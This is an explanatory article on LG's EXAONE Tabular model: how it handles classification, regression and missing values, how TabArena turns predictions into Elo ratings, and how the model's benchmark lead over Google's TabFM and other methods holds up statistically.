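|---|---|
| Sound | 00000 |
| Leaking | 11100 |
| Swollen | 00111 |
| Short-circuited | 11011 |

Each position defines a binary task. The first, for example, separates leaking and short-circuited cells from sound and swollen ones. Suppose the five predictions for a new cell are 11110. No codeword matches exactly, but the codeword for "leaking" differs in only one position, while the others differ in at least two. The software would therefore choose "leaking", which corrects one wrong prediction. LG AI Research lists as a limitation that the method takes more computation as the number of classes grows,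 and names an output without a fixed number of classes as possible future work.

### Predicting a number

The regression model could, for example, predict how many ampere-hours a battery cell will hold. For each row, the network produces 999 quantiles at levels from 0.001 to 0.999, as TabICLv2 does. If the 0.9 quantile is 20, the model predicts a 90 percent chance that the cell will hold less than 20 ampere-hours.

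Pinball loss is the usual measure of error for a single quantile. For a level τ, a predicted quantile q and an outcome y, it is

τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

If the predicted 0.9 quantile is 20 and the outcome is 18, the loss is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the outcome is 25, the loss is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Each unit of underprediction adds nine times as much loss as a unit of overprediction.

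This uneven penalty makes the true quantile the best prediction. Raising q slightly increases the loss by 0.1 times the amount raised when the outcome is below q, and lowers it by 0.9 times that amount when the outcome is above q. The two effects balance when outcomes fall below q nine times as often as above it, which makes q the 0.9 quantile.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, extends the measure to a whole predicted distribution. It is twice the average pinball loss over all levels:

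CRPS = 2 ∫₀¹ (pinball loss at level τ) dτ

We can roughly approximate the calculation with three quantile levels. Suppose the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles are 10, 15 and 20, and the outcome is 18. The pinball losses are 0.8, 1.5 and 0.2. Their average is 0.833, and twice that is 1.67. The next table compares this forecast with a wider one.

| Forecast | Quantiles | Score if the outcome is 18 | Score if the outcome is 30 |
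|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10, 15, 20 | 1.67 | 12.33 |
| Wide | 4, 15, 26 | 2.47 | 9.13 |

A lower CRPS is better, so the narrow forecast scores better when the outcome falls inside its range and worse when the outcome is far outside it. CRPS has the same unit as the quantity being forecast, and for a forecast with no spread it equals the absolute error.

The regression model's *predict* call reduces the 999 quantiles to one number. The software first sorts them, because a network can place the 0.41 quantile slightly below the 0.40 quantile. It then averages them from level 0.001 to level 0.999, leaving out the most extreme 0.1 percent at each end. LG AI Research chose this trimmed mean because root mean squared error, a common measure of accuracy, is lowest when a model predicts the mean. The median can be far from the mean when a few values are very large. If the 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and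 0.9 quantiles of a repair bill are 2, 3, 4, 7 and 20, the median is 4, but the average from level 0.1 to level 0.9, interpolating linearly between the quantiles, is 6.25. Users can select the median instead in the settings.

The regression model also prepares tables differently. It accepts up to 1,024 columns and narrows wider tables with an F-test, which measures how strong a linear relationship each column alone has with the target. The test doesn't require running the network, but it can miss columns that matter only in combination. For example, if capacity is high when temperature and humidity are both high or both low, neither column may show a trend by itself.

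The software then adds 16 columns by singular value decomposition, which finds the weighted combinations of columns that account for most of the variation. If the readings from fifty temperature sensors rise and fall together, one added column can represent them all. The added columns do not improve every prediction, so by default the software runs the eight-member ensemble once with them and once without, for a total of 16 members.

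On large tables, *fit* also calculates how much weight to give each member. It sets aside 20 percent of the labelled rows, predicts them from the rest and finds the non-negative weights that give the smallest squared error. It scales these weights to add up to 1, then averages them with equal weights, counting the fitted weights for 75 percent and the equal ones for 25 percent. A member with a fitted weight of 0.40 ends up with 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 1/16, or about 0.32, and a member with a fitted weight of zero still gets about 0.016. The equal weights limit the damage if the rows set aside are unusual. The calculation needs at least 2,000 rows set aside, so the table must have about 10,000 labelled rows. On smaller tables, all members count equally.

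### Ensembling and missing values in LG's descriptions

LG AI Research reports that EXAONE Tabular achieved its TabArena ratings "without per-dataset tuning or ensembling". The released software does run an ensemble of eight members by default, and Eo mentions the "8-model ensemble" when comparing the model with TabFM. LG's phrase makes sense as a contrast with methods that are tuned on each dataset before their best versions are combined, since EXAONE Tabular uses one default configuration throughout. However, when a regression table is large enough, that default fits the weight given to each member to the user's own data, which is a modest form of per-dataset ensembling.

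Eo's description of inference as "a single forward pass" needs a similar qualification. A forward pass is one run of data through the network, and each member needs its own, so a default classification takes eight passes. If the table has more than 100 columns, there is one more in *fit*.

The ensemble may account for part of the model's accuracy. Grabocka compared five models, including EXAONE Tabular, on a reduced version of TabArena, both with each model using its own kind of ensemble and with each running once on a single standardised table. In the single runs, TabFM had no statistically significant lead over Grabocka's own model, FTFM. Grabocka concluded that part of the performance reported for such models comes from ensembling. The evidence is limited because a real lead can fail to reach significance on 38 datasets, and the result concerns TabFM more directly than EXAONE Tabular.

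LG's accounts of how the model handles missing values are harder to reconcile. According to 황, LG said at the launch that the model can analyse the relationships in the remaining information when some values are missing. Eo adds that it accepts missing values "without requiring separate imputation", so nobody has to fill the gaps with estimates first, and that its representation directly includes whether a value is present or absent. But according to LG AI Research's documentation of the released software, the built-in preprocessor fills each gap with the column's mean.

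Suppose a new cell, G, arrives with a voltage of 3.60 V and no temperature. The five labelled cells average 30.4 °C, so the software enters 30.4. Eo is right in the practical sense that the user does not have to fill the gap, and G's voltage still informs the prediction. But the documentation describes no marker to distinguish G from a cell measured at 30.4 °C. If the same average fills many rows, the network might learn to recognise it as a sign of a gap, though less reliably than with a marker. A factory whose thermometers tend to fail on overheated cells could record this by adding a column with 1 for a missing temperature and 0 for a measured one.

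### Limits on large tables

If there are more labelled rows than a configured limit, the software uses only a sample of them. A factory with millions of inspected cells therefore can't assume that each one contributes to a prediction. LG AI Research suggests remedies for future versions, such as compressing the support set, choosing representative rows or retrieving the rows most similar to each new case. It says each would need testing, because saving time and memory may reduce accuracy.

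The software also repeats work. It splits long lists of new rows into chunks to save memory, but processes the support set again for every chunk and every ensemble member. With 20 chunks and eight members, it processes the support set 160 times, although eight would be enough if it stored the intermediate results. The network can already store them for attention across rows, but the default software does not use this feature yet.

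If the graphics processor runs out of memory, the software stops with an error. LG AI Research recommends setting a lower memory limit first, which slows the calculation but leaves the results practically unchanged. The next option is to use fewer ensemble members, which lowers accuracy somewhat. Using fewer labelled rows reduces accuracy the most, but it is the only one of these steps that lowers the minimum memory the support set requires.

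LG AI Research does not guarantee accuracy or speed for tables much larger than those it tested, so firms with such tables have to check the results on their own data. The software does not work with the automatic cross-validation in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. Cross-validation repeatedly hides part of the labelled data and tests the predictions for it, and users have to write that loop themselves.

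## How does TabArena turn predictions into an Elo score?

TabArena hides some of the labels in 51 public datasets, has each method predict them from the remaining rows, and compares every pair of methods to see which does better on each dataset. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues introduced it in *TabArena* (June 2025) as a "living" benchmark, meaning its maintainers keep adding methods and fixing errors. Cheng and colleagues report that it ranked 99 entries by October 2026.

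### Choosing the datasets

Two of the paper's authors started with 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and checked them by hand against ten rules, five of which concern the task itself. The task must not duplicate another in the benchmark. Its data must come from real observations, not from a formula or simulation. It must be a natural problem for tables, which rules out at least 16 sets of handwritten digits or letters that earlier benchmarks had turned into columns of numbers. Someone must have published the data for use in prediction. A random division into training and test rows must suit the original problem.

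The other five rules are more practical. A dataset must have 500 to 250,000 training rows, have a licence that allows scientific use, and be automatically downloadable. It must not have been preprocessed in a way that leaks the answers, and it must not raise obvious ethical concerns.

Applying these rules took judgement. Erickson and colleagues kept 76,000 records of truck components because predicting failures saves work and can prevent accidents. They dropped a 1973 dataset on the occupations of fathers and sons because its collectors wanted to test a hypothesis about families and had no use for more accurate predictions.

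The rule about random division removed 68 of the 119 datasets that had passed every other rule. A random division suits data that are independent and identically distributed (IID), where any row could just as well have been a training row or a test row. It works for a battery factory that wants predictions for cells from the same production run as its labelled ones, but not for one that uses January's cells to predict March's, or one plant's cells to predict another's.

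| Task | Datasets | Error measure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classification | 30 | 1 − ROC AUC | whether a customer will leave a bank |
| Multiclass classification | 8 | log-loss | a pregnant woman's level of health risk |
| Regression | 13 | root mean squared error | the price of a used Fiat 500 |

Most of the tables are small. Cheng and colleagues count 29 with fewer than 10,000 rows and two with more than 100,000. Erickson and colleagues therefore limit their claims to small and medium-sized tables with independent rows. They leave other cases to later work, including very small and very large tables, data whose rows are ordered in time or divided into groups, and tasks such as anomaly detection. The newer benchmark BeyondArena covers some of these.

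TabArena's datasets mostly fit within EXAONE Tabular's limits. None has more than eight classes, so the model never uses its codewords, which are for datasets with more than ten. But five of the 38 classification datasets have more than 100 columns, the most its classification network accepts. Two have over 1,600, so the default software discards about 94 percent of their columns.

### Testing on hidden labels

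The benchmark divides each dataset at random into three parts. A method gets the labels of two parts and predicts those of the third, and each part serves once as the test set. The benchmark does this for ten random divisions of each dataset with fewer than 2,500 rows and three of each larger one, because luck affects results more in small samples. The 17 small datasets get 30 tests each and the other 34 get nine each, for a total of 816.

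For methods with adjustable settings, the benchmark must also choose those settings without using the test labels. It does this with nested cross-validation, which runs one cross-validation inside another. The benchmark divides the training rows again, into eight parts, and checks each candidate on one part after training it on the other seven. In a dataset of 900 rows, 600 are for training, so each inner run trains on 525 rows and checks the result on 75. Boosted trees and ordinary neural networks then average the predictions of their eight trained versions, while foundation models receive all 600 labelled rows as their support set.

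A method can enter in three settings:

- **Default** uses the settings that its developers recommend.
- **Tuned** tries the default and 200 random alternatives, and keeps whichever does best in the inner checks.
- **Tuned and ensembled** combines the predictions of several of these versions, with weights.

Each setting is a separate entry with its own rating. The next table gives some Elo ratings from the 2025 paper. RealMLP is a neural network that users train from scratch on each dataset.

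| Method | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 1,432 | 1,475 | 1,489 |
| XGBoost | 1,229 | 1,409 | 1,446 |
| LightGBM | 1,206 | 1,450 | 1,532 |
| RealMLP | 1,246 | 1,349 | 1,569 |
| TabICL | 1,388 | not entered | not entered |

CatBoost gained 57 points from tuning and ensembling, while RealMLP gained 323 and rose to first place. Tuning and ensembling also raised RealMLP's median training time per 1,000 rows from 22 seconds to about 1.8 hours. EXAONE Tabular avoids this added time because it uses a single default configuration.

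### Scoring the predictions

ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a method ranks cases. It equals the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen defective cell a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen sound one. Suppose two defective cells get risks of 60 and 30 percent, and three sound cells get 40, 20 and 10 percent. Pairing each defective cell with each sound one makes six pairs, and the defective cell has the higher risk in five of them, so the ROC AUC is 0.83 and the error is 0.17.

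Dividing all five risks by ten would not change this score, because the order would stay the same. Since 30 of the 38 classification datasets use ROC AUC, a classification rating mostly reflects how well a method orders cases. It is a much weaker measure of whether 15 percent of the cells given a 15 percent risk fail, which matters to a factory that rechecks cells above a certain risk.

TabArena scores multiclass tasks by log-loss, the average of the −log *q* loss from TabPFN's training, so this score does depend on the probabilities. It scores regression tasks by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Large misses count for more than they would in an ordinary average. For example, errors of 1 and 7 give a result of 5, while their ordinary average is 4.

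TabArena averages each method's errors over the 9 or 30 tests on a dataset, which gives one error per method and dataset. If a method cannot run on a dataset, TabArena fills in the error of a default random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained separately on a random sample of the rows. TabArena's maintainers describe this in the documentation as "punishing the model" for its limits.

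The penalty can be large. TabPFN v2 could handle only 33 of the 51 datasets in the 2025 study. Its tuned ensemble had the lowest error on 11 datasets, more than any other entry, but it ranked only eleventh by Elo because the random forest's errors were used for the other 18. On those 33 datasets alone, it led by a wide margin.

### Who runs the tests

Under the procedure in the 2025 paper, developers submit results to the leaderboard through TabArena's public code repository. They include code that reproduces the results and confirm that they have not misused the test data. If developers ask for verification, the maintainers review the code and repeat a random sample of the tests. Results that pass go on the main leaderboard, and unverified ones go on a separate one.

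These checks should catch results that nobody can reproduce, but they cannot show how many versions of a model its developers tried before submitting the best one. Because anyone can download the test labels, a developer could fit a model to the benchmark to some extent without training it on the 51 datasets.

The maintainers also have ties to competing models. David Holzmüller co-wrote RealMLP and TabICL, and Lennart Purucker co-wrote TabPFN v2. According to *Beyond IID* (2026), the paper that introduced BeyondArena, Purucker and Nick Erickson are now affiliated with Prior Labs. If these ties had any influence, they would be more likely to help LG's rivals than LG.

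### From errors to ratings

Arpad Elo devised the rating system for chess players. If method A's rating is d points above method B's, A's expected share of wins against B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Lead in points | Odds of winning | Expected share of wins | Expected wins on 38 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 19.0 |
| 11 | 1.07 to 1 | 52% | 19.6 |
| 110 | 1.9 to 1 | 65% | 24.8 |
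| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% | 34.5 |

An 11-point lead, such as the one LG reported over TabFM, is worth less than one extra win on the 38 classification datasets.

TabArena calculates Elo scores from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas chess federations update ratings as players complete more games. On each dataset, TabArena compares every pair of entries once, and the entry with the lower error wins. The 99 entries form 4,851 pairs, which gives 247,401 comparisons across 51 datasets.

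evaluma's *Ranking Models by Head-to-Head Dominance*, a tutorial for a software package that adopts TabArena's method, explains the next step. The program chooses the ratings by maximum likelihood, which means finding those that make the observed wins and losses most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

With only two methods, we can do this by hand. Suppose A has the lower error on 30 of 40 datasets. If its chance of winning each contest is p, the logarithm of the probability of these results is

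30 ln p + 10 ln(1 − p)

The derivative is 30/p − 10/(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.75. Solving the Elo formula for d gives a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.75/0.25), or 191 points.

With many methods, setting the derivative for each rating to zero gives one equation per method. For method i and N datasets, it is

wins of i = N × Σ P(i beats j), summed over all other methods j

Under the fitted ratings, each method's expected number of wins therefore equals its actual number. A higher rating raises a method's chance of beating each opponent, so a method with more wins always has a higher rating. A method's rank on a dataset is one plus the number of methods that beat it there, so Elo puts methods in the same order as their average rank. The 44 entries in the 2025 paper's full table have the same order by both measures.

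The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would not change the predictions. TabArena fixes the scale by giving the default random forest a rating of 1,000. EXAONE Tabular was rated 1,760 for classification in August, so it should beat that forest on 98.8 percent of datasets. BeyondArena gives 1,000 to a default XGBoost instead, so its ratings are on a different scale.

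### Error bars

A different choice of datasets would have produced somewhat different ratings, and TabArena estimates how different by bootstrapping. The program draws 51 datasets at random from the 51, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and fits the ratings again. A method's confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95 percent of its ratings after many rounds.

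Erickson and colleagues used 100 rounds but did not say whether each round redraws datasets or individual contests. evaluma redraws contests within each dataset, so every dataset appears in every round. Redrawing whole datasets better shows how much a rating depends on which datasets the curators chose.

In the 2025 results, RealMLP had the highest rating, 1,569, with an interval from 1,542 to 1,595. The next method was rated 1,552, with an interval from 1,523 to 1,573. These intervals measure uncertainty about each method's distance from the random forest, whose rating is fixed. If two methods do poorly on the same datasets, their ratings will move up and down together when the datasets change, so even an 11-point lead can be more certain than overlapping intervals of this width suggest. Testing the lead requires comparing the two methods directly on each dataset.

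### Small wins and large losses

An Elo rating doesn't depend on the size of a win. In this invented example, P narrowly beats Q on two datasets but has twice Q's error on a third.

| Dataset | Error of P | Error of Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.101 | P |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.202 | P |
| 3 | 0.300 | 0.150 | Q |

P wins two out of three contests, which puts it 120 points ahead. A user who didn't know what kind of dataset to expect would probably still prefer Q, because it does almost as well as P on the first two and avoids a large error on the third.

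The leaderboard therefore also reports improvability, the percentage by which the best method's error on a dataset is lower than the method's own:

improvability = (error − best error) / error × 100%

Q's improvability is about 1 percent on each of the first two datasets and zero on the third, for an average of 0.7 percent. P's is zero, zero and 50 percent, for an average of 16.7 percent. Lower is better, so Q ranks first on this measure. Elo and improvability can also rank real models differently. In the 2025 paper, LightGBM's tuned ensemble had a higher Elo rating than CatBoost's, 1,532 against 1,489, but CatBoost's had the better improvability, 7.6 percent against 8.3 percent.

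Harmonic rank, which is the number of datasets divided by the sum of 1/rank, favours specialists. A method that comes 1st on one dataset and 19th on another has the same average rank as one that comes 10th on both, but its harmonic rank is 1.9 instead of 10. This helps when choosing methods to combine, since a specialist can contribute where the others do badly. TabPFN v2's tuned ensemble, eleventh by Elo, had the best harmonic rank of all 44 entries.

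*Beyond IID* recommends Elo to researchers with no particular reason to prefer another measure. A compromise is to count very small differences as draws. In an example invented by evaluma, this lowered the leader's rating from 1,312 to 1,224 without changing the ranking.

Small differences are common at the top of TabArena. Oh (2026), in *Position*, analysed its results as of December 2025 and found that the two best models on binary tasks differed by 0.0001 in average error. Oh then compared the top 20 models in pairs and tested whether the one with the better average also won on more than 60 percent of datasets, led by more than a small margin relative to the variation between datasets, and kept its lead if a fifth of the datasets were removed. At least one of these tests failed for 61 percent of pairs on binary tasks and 59 percent on multiclass tasks.

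Oh ranked the models by average error rather than Elo, so the failure rates do not carry over directly to Elo leads. On the eight multiclass datasets, only 7 percent of pairs of models showed a statistically significant difference, compared with 44 percent on the 30 binary ones. Eight datasets are too few to separate most of the leading models, so a first place on multiclass tasks alone is weak evidence that a model is better than its rivals.

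### Why other entries can change the order

A method's rating also depends on which other methods are on the leaderboard. Suppose A, B and C compete on three datasets, and then two new methods, N1 and N2, join while the errors of A, B and C stay the same.

| Dataset | Order before, best first | Order after, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | A, N1, N2, B, C |
| 2 | B, A, C | N1, N2, B, A, C |
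| 3 | B, A, C | N1, N2, B, A, C |

Before the new methods are added, B has five wins and A has four, so B ranks higher. On the first dataset, A beats both new methods and B loses to both. On the other two datasets, A and B both lose to the new methods. A now has six wins and B still has five, so A moves ahead, although B still beats A on two of the three datasets.

The newcomers also change the fitted ratings, moving B from 120 points above A to about 77 points below. We can leave out C because it loses every contest, so no finite rating fits its results.

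Something similar may have happened in the 2025 paper. Erickson and colleagues name TabM, LightGBM and RealMLP as the top three, apparently in that order, on a leaderboard without the foundation models TabPFN v2 and TabICL. TabM, like RealMLP, is a neural network trained anew for each dataset. In the full table, which includes the foundation models, RealMLP comes first, TabM second and LightGBM third.

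Closely related entries can have a particularly strong effect on other methods' ratings. If N1 and N2 are the default and tuned settings of one method, that method counts twice against every other method. In the same way, a developer who releases several similar versions of a model can unintentionally shift the ratings of other companies' models.

For the same reason, two Elo ratings are comparable only if they come from the same list of entries. *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports ratings on TabArena's 51 datasets and also sets the default random forest at 1,000. But it compares its models only with default configurations of other methods, on one test per dataset, so a rating of 1,500 there is not equivalent to 1,500 on the public leaderboard.

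Improvability can change too, because a new method may lower the best error on some datasets. But a new method can't change how many times one existing method has beaten another, as long as their errors and the datasets stay the same.

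## Did EXAONE Tabular beat Google's TabFM?

In August 2026, EXAONE Tabular had a slightly higher rating than TabFM on TabArena's 38 classification datasets, but TabFM was ahead on the 13 regression datasets and on all 51 together. The classification lead was too small to distinguish from chance, and Google's later figures suggest that TabFM won more of the head-to-head comparisons. LG has a stronger case on speed, because EXAONE Tabular achieved similar ratings with about one eleventh of TabFM's prediction time.

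### TabFM and its versions

Google released TabFM on 30 June 2026. Kong and Das (2026), in *Introducing TabFM*, say it combines TabPFN's alternating attention across columns and rows with TabICL's compression of each row into one vector. Google trained it on hundreds of millions of artificial datasets from structural causal models and, like LG, used no real tables. Anyone can download the parameters for non-commercial use, and customers of BigQuery, Google's cloud database, can run the model with a single command.

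When LG made its announcement, Google had published software, parameters and test results. Google Research's *tabfm*, the guide to the software, states that it does not include a technical report. Cheng and colleagues wrote at the end of October that Google still had not released one, but they had missed *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026), a report from September that describes the model.

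Published figures for TabFM's size differ widely. Eo gives 1.64 billion parameters, and Kong and colleagues describe a version with 408.7 million. Cheng and colleagues write that it has roughly double the parameters of TabICL, which would put TabFM below 60 million.

Google's specifications confirm Eo's figure for the released TabFM model, which is about 79 times as large as EXAONE Tabular. Nearly all of TabFM's parameters are in the 24 layers of the final stage. If a row's vector has w numbers, each layer has 4w² parameters for attention and 12w² for the feed-forward step, so the 24 layers have 384w². The vector consists of eight summary tokens placed end to end. In the version that Kong and colleagues describe, each token has 128 numbers, so w is 1,024 and the layers have 403 million parameters. In the released model, each token has 256 numbers, according to Google Research's *TabFM 1.0.0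 (PyTorch)*, so w is 2,048 and the layers have 1.61 billion. The rest of the network brings the total to about 1.64 billion. Ning, Biloš and colleagues (2026) list 1.65 billion for the regression version in *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models*.

Google and LG both describe their models as predicting in a single forward pass, but Google's software averages several. The default is 32 ensemble members, according to the documentation of *tabfm-rs*, an independent reimplementation. EXAONE Tabular uses eight for classification.

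Google also offers a stronger setting, which Kong and Das call TabFM-Ensemble and the September report calls TabFM+. Half of its 32 members receive extra columns, some made by multiplying random pairs of columns and others by singular value decomposition. The software fits a weight for each member and, for classification, corrects probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. In Kong and colleagues' tests, these additions raised TabFM's rating by 69 points on classification and 134 on regression.

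In a third version, TabFM-Auto, the language model Gemini 3.8 Flash spends up to six hours writing and testing programs that prepare each dataset. For a dataset on aircraft wing noise, Gemini added the Reynolds number, a standard quantity in the physics of airflow. TabFM-Auto scored 172 points higher than plain TabFM on classification and 337 points higher on regression. Either of these versions would have put Google clearly ahead of EXAONE Tabular on both tasks.

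### The August ratings

LG AI Research compares EXAONE Tabular with TabFM's default setting, using ratings from the official TabArena leaderboard.

| Datasets | EXAONE Tabular | TabFM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (38) | 1,759 | 1,746 | +13 |
| Regression (13) | 1,883 | 1,993 | −110 |
| All (51) | 1,755 | 1,765 | −10 |

EXAONE Tabular's overall rating is lower than both its classification and regression ratings. This is possible because TabArena fits the three sets of ratings separately, setting the default random forest to 1,000 points in each, so the overall rating is not an average of the other two. Cheng and colleagues' October ratings show the same pattern.

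The Investor and other outlets reported ratings that gave a lead of 11 points instead of 13, probably because LG took the two pairs of ratings from the leaderboard on different days and new entries shifted them slightly in between. Kong and colleagues' ratings, which come from a pool of 67 entries, differ more and reverse the order on classification, with TabFM at 1,768.6 and EXAONE Tabular at 1,768.0.

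### Could the classification lead be chance?

If two models were equally good, each would win about 19 of the 38 classification datasets, but one could easily win 22 by luck. In a sign test, which counts only wins and losses, a model needs at least 26 wins before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5 percent level. That corresponds to a lead of about 134 Elo points.

LG announced an 11-point lead, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 52 percent. A lead that small would need about 3,800 datasets to be statistically significant. TabArena runs 594 classification tests, but repeated tests on one dataset reuse the same rows, so they provide much less evidence than 594 separate datasets would.

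The error bars are also much larger than the lead. In Cheng and colleagues' October table, the error bar for EXAONE Tabular's classification rating extends 85 points above the rating and 53 below, and TabFM's extends 117 points below its own rating. Error bars this wide show how much the ratings depend on which datasets the benchmark contains, though their overlap does not prove that the two models are equal.

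Small changes in how a model runs can shift its rating by more than 11 points. Ning and colleagues adjusted 0.0033 percent of TabFM's parameters separately for each dataset and raised its overall rating by 20 points. They raised TabPFN-3's rating by 21 points by averaging 32 runs instead of eight. A larger ensemble might raise EXAONE Tabular's rating by a similar amount, and a smaller one might lower TabFM's. The August ratings compare the two models at their default settings, so they cannot show which network is better.

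### Direct contests and the size of errors

The head-to-head results between the two models are more informative than their ratings. Eo reports that EXAONE Tabular won on 65 to 92 percent of datasets against every foundation model except TabFM, but does not give the figure for TabFM. In tests by Kong and colleagues, TabFM won 65.7 percent of its contests with EXAONE Tabular, with ties counting as half a win.

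That percentage covers both classification and regression, but it means TabFM won at least about 53 percent of the classification tests. TabArena has 816 tests, 594 for classification and 222 for regression. TabFM won 65.7 percent of them, or about 536, so even if it won all 222 regression tests, it must also have won about 314 classification tests.

TabFM could win most of these contests and still have the same classification rating as EXAONE Tabular because equal ratings mean roughly equal total wins. EXAONE Tabular must have made up for its losses to TabFM by beating the other 65 entries more often than TabFM did. This would happen if TabFM usually finished slightly ahead of EXAONE Tabular but ranked far below it on a few datasets.

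Kong and colleagues also report the geometric mean of the errors, an average in which the same percentage change counts equally on every dataset. Lower is better for both this measure and improvability.

| Measure | EXAONE Tabular | TabFM |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, geometric mean error | 0.1009 | 0.0957 |
| Classification, improvability | 9.47% | 6.10% |
| Regression, geometric mean error | 16.58 | 16.40 |
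| Regression, improvability | 3.64% | 2.62% |

EXAONE Tabular's errors were about 5 percent larger than TabFM's on classification and about 1 percent larger on regression. By this measure, it was further behind on classification, the task for which LG announced a first place.

Google ran these tests on its own model, and the report describes a version with 408.7 million parameters, which is smaller than the one Google released. But the two versions seem to perform similarly. On classification, TabFM leads TabPFN-3 by 127 points in Google's table and 111 in LG's. On regression, it leads by 189 in Google's and 200 in LG's.

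### What a claim to be the best requires

According to The Asia Business Daily, LG announced that both models were "SOTA", or state-of-the-art. Oh argues that researchers use this term too freely. The best average score shows only that a model ranks first on one benchmark, but readers may assume that its lead is also large, consistent and stable. Oh's three tests check for these qualities.

Oh checked these assumptions on ten public leaderboards for language, images, speech, tables and time series. At least one assumption failed in more than half of over 1,000 comparisons between leading models. The rate was 58 percent on TabArena's regression datasets and similar on its binary and multiclass datasets. The most common problem on TabArena was that the order of two models depended on a few datasets. For 59 percent of pairs on the binary tasks, removing six or fewer of the 30 datasets could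 reverse the order. Oh explains that boosted trees and neural networks do well on different kinds of table, so the mix of datasets affects which model leads.

One objection is that a model has to fail only one of three tests to count against the leaderboard, which raises the percentages. Oh replies that the thresholds are lenient. For example, the consistency test requires wins on just over 60 percent of datasets, while earlier work recommended 75 percent. The percentages also stayed above 50 when Oh relaxed any one threshold.

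Another objection is that users only want the model with the best average. Oh accepts that an average is a reasonable basis for choosing a model, but not for claiming that the model is superior. Adding tasks may not make a lead less fragile. On a language benchmark with 57 subjects, leads were about as fragile with all 57 as with seven.

EXAONE Tabular's classification lead would not pass the consistency test. The Elo gap implies a 52 percent win rate, but Google's figures imply at most 47 percent. Oh recommends wording such as "ranks first on this benchmark", along with win rates and the size of the differences. LG's statement that the model ranked first in TabArena's classification category follows that advice, but calling it "SOTA" does not. Eo's published win rates would have supported the claim better if they had included TabFM, the only close rival.

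### Was regression "on par"?

Eo writes that EXAONE Tabular's regression performance was "on par" with TabFM's. In LG's own table, it was 110 points behind, so TabFM would be expected to win on about 8.5 of 13 datasets.

Two arguments support Eo's wording. With only 13 datasets, a model would need 11 wins, or a lead of almost 300 points, for a sign test to rule out chance at the 5 percent level. The errors in Google's tests also differed by only about 1 percent, which may not matter to someone estimating house prices.

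But the same standard has to apply to both tasks. If a 110-point deficit counts as a tie, so does a 13-point lead, and EXAONE Tabular did not beat TabFM on classification. Treating the 13-point lead as a first place means treating the 110-point deficit as a clear second place.

The default settings also favour EXAONE Tabular on regression. Its defaults include columns from singular value decomposition and, on large tables, fitted weights for the ensemble members. Google reserves both techniques for TabFM+, which mixes fitted and equal weights in the same 75 to 25 ratio as EXAONE Tabular. TabFM therefore led by 110 points without either technique.

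### TabPFN-3, tuned trees and AutoGluon

EXAONE Tabular's lead over other methods is much larger. It led TabPFN-3 by 124 points on classification, with fewer than half as many parameters. That lead implies an expected win rate of 67 percent, or between 25 and 26 of the 38 datasets, close to the 26 that a sign test requires for significance. On regression, it led by 90 points.

EXAONE Tabular clearly beat gradient-boosted trees. LightGBM, the best of the three usual tree programs, had a classification rating of 1,415 after tuning and ensembling, ahead of CatBoost at 1,398 and XGBoost at 1,364. EXAONE Tabular's rating was 344 points higher than LightGBM's, which corresponds to wins on about 33 of 38 datasets.

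AutoGluon, a program that automatically trains many kinds of model on a dataset and combines them, is harder to beat. Version 1.4 already included TabPFN v2, and Erickson and colleagues found in 2025 that such combinations were the strongest approach to tabular data. Eo states that EXAONE Tabular outperformed a four-hour run of AutoGluon on both tasks, and Google's table supports this.

| Method | Classification | Regression |
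|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular | 1,768 | 1,973 |
| AutoGluon 1.5, "extreme" setting | 1,670 | 1,851 |
| AutoGluon 1.4, four hours | 1,622 | 1,732 |

This is good evidence for LG because it comes from a competitor. But EXAONE Tabular's advantage over the newer AutoGluon comes from winning more often. Their geometric mean errors on classification are almost the same (0.1009 and 0.1010). TabPFN-3 had slightly smaller regression errors than EXAONE Tabular (16.51 against 16.58), despite a rating 107 points lower. A user who cares about the size of errors gains less from switching to EXAONE Tabular than the ratings suggest.

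### Accuracy for a given cost

LG AI Research lists the median time each method took per 1,000 rows on TabArena. For the tree-based models, preparation time includes training. Nori-30M is a foundation model with results only for regression, and TabSwift is a fast foundation model that handles both regression and classification.

| Method | Preparation (s) | Prediction (s) | Classification | Regression |
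|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabSwift | 1.18 | 0.072 | 1,339 | 1,397 |
| Nori-30M | 0.53 | 0.080 | – | 1,753 |
| TabICLv2 | 2.05 | 0.151 | 1,574 | 1,672 |
| CatBoost, tuned and ensembled | 1,346.21 | 0.344 | 1,398 | 1,484 |
| TabPFN-3 | 3.66 | 0.399 | 1,635 | 1,793 |
| EXAONE Tabular | 5.79 | 0.605 | 1,759 | 1,883 |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 417.05 | 2.639 | 1,415 | 1,477 |
| TabFM | 38.81 | 6.985 | 1,746 | 1,993 |

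At these speeds, predictions for a million rows would take EXAONE Tabular about ten minutes and TabFM almost two hours. TabFM has 79 times as many parameters but takes only 11.5 times as long, even though it runs four times as many ensemble members on classification. If both models used their default ensembles, a single run of TabFM took only about three times as long as a single run of EXAONE Tabular. One reason the difference is smaller than the parameter counts suggest is that EXAONE Tabular keeps a token for every entry in the table, while TabFM compresses each row before its largest stage. Eo is right that EXAONE Tabular uses less compute, but its having 1/80th of the parameters is a poor measure of how much less.

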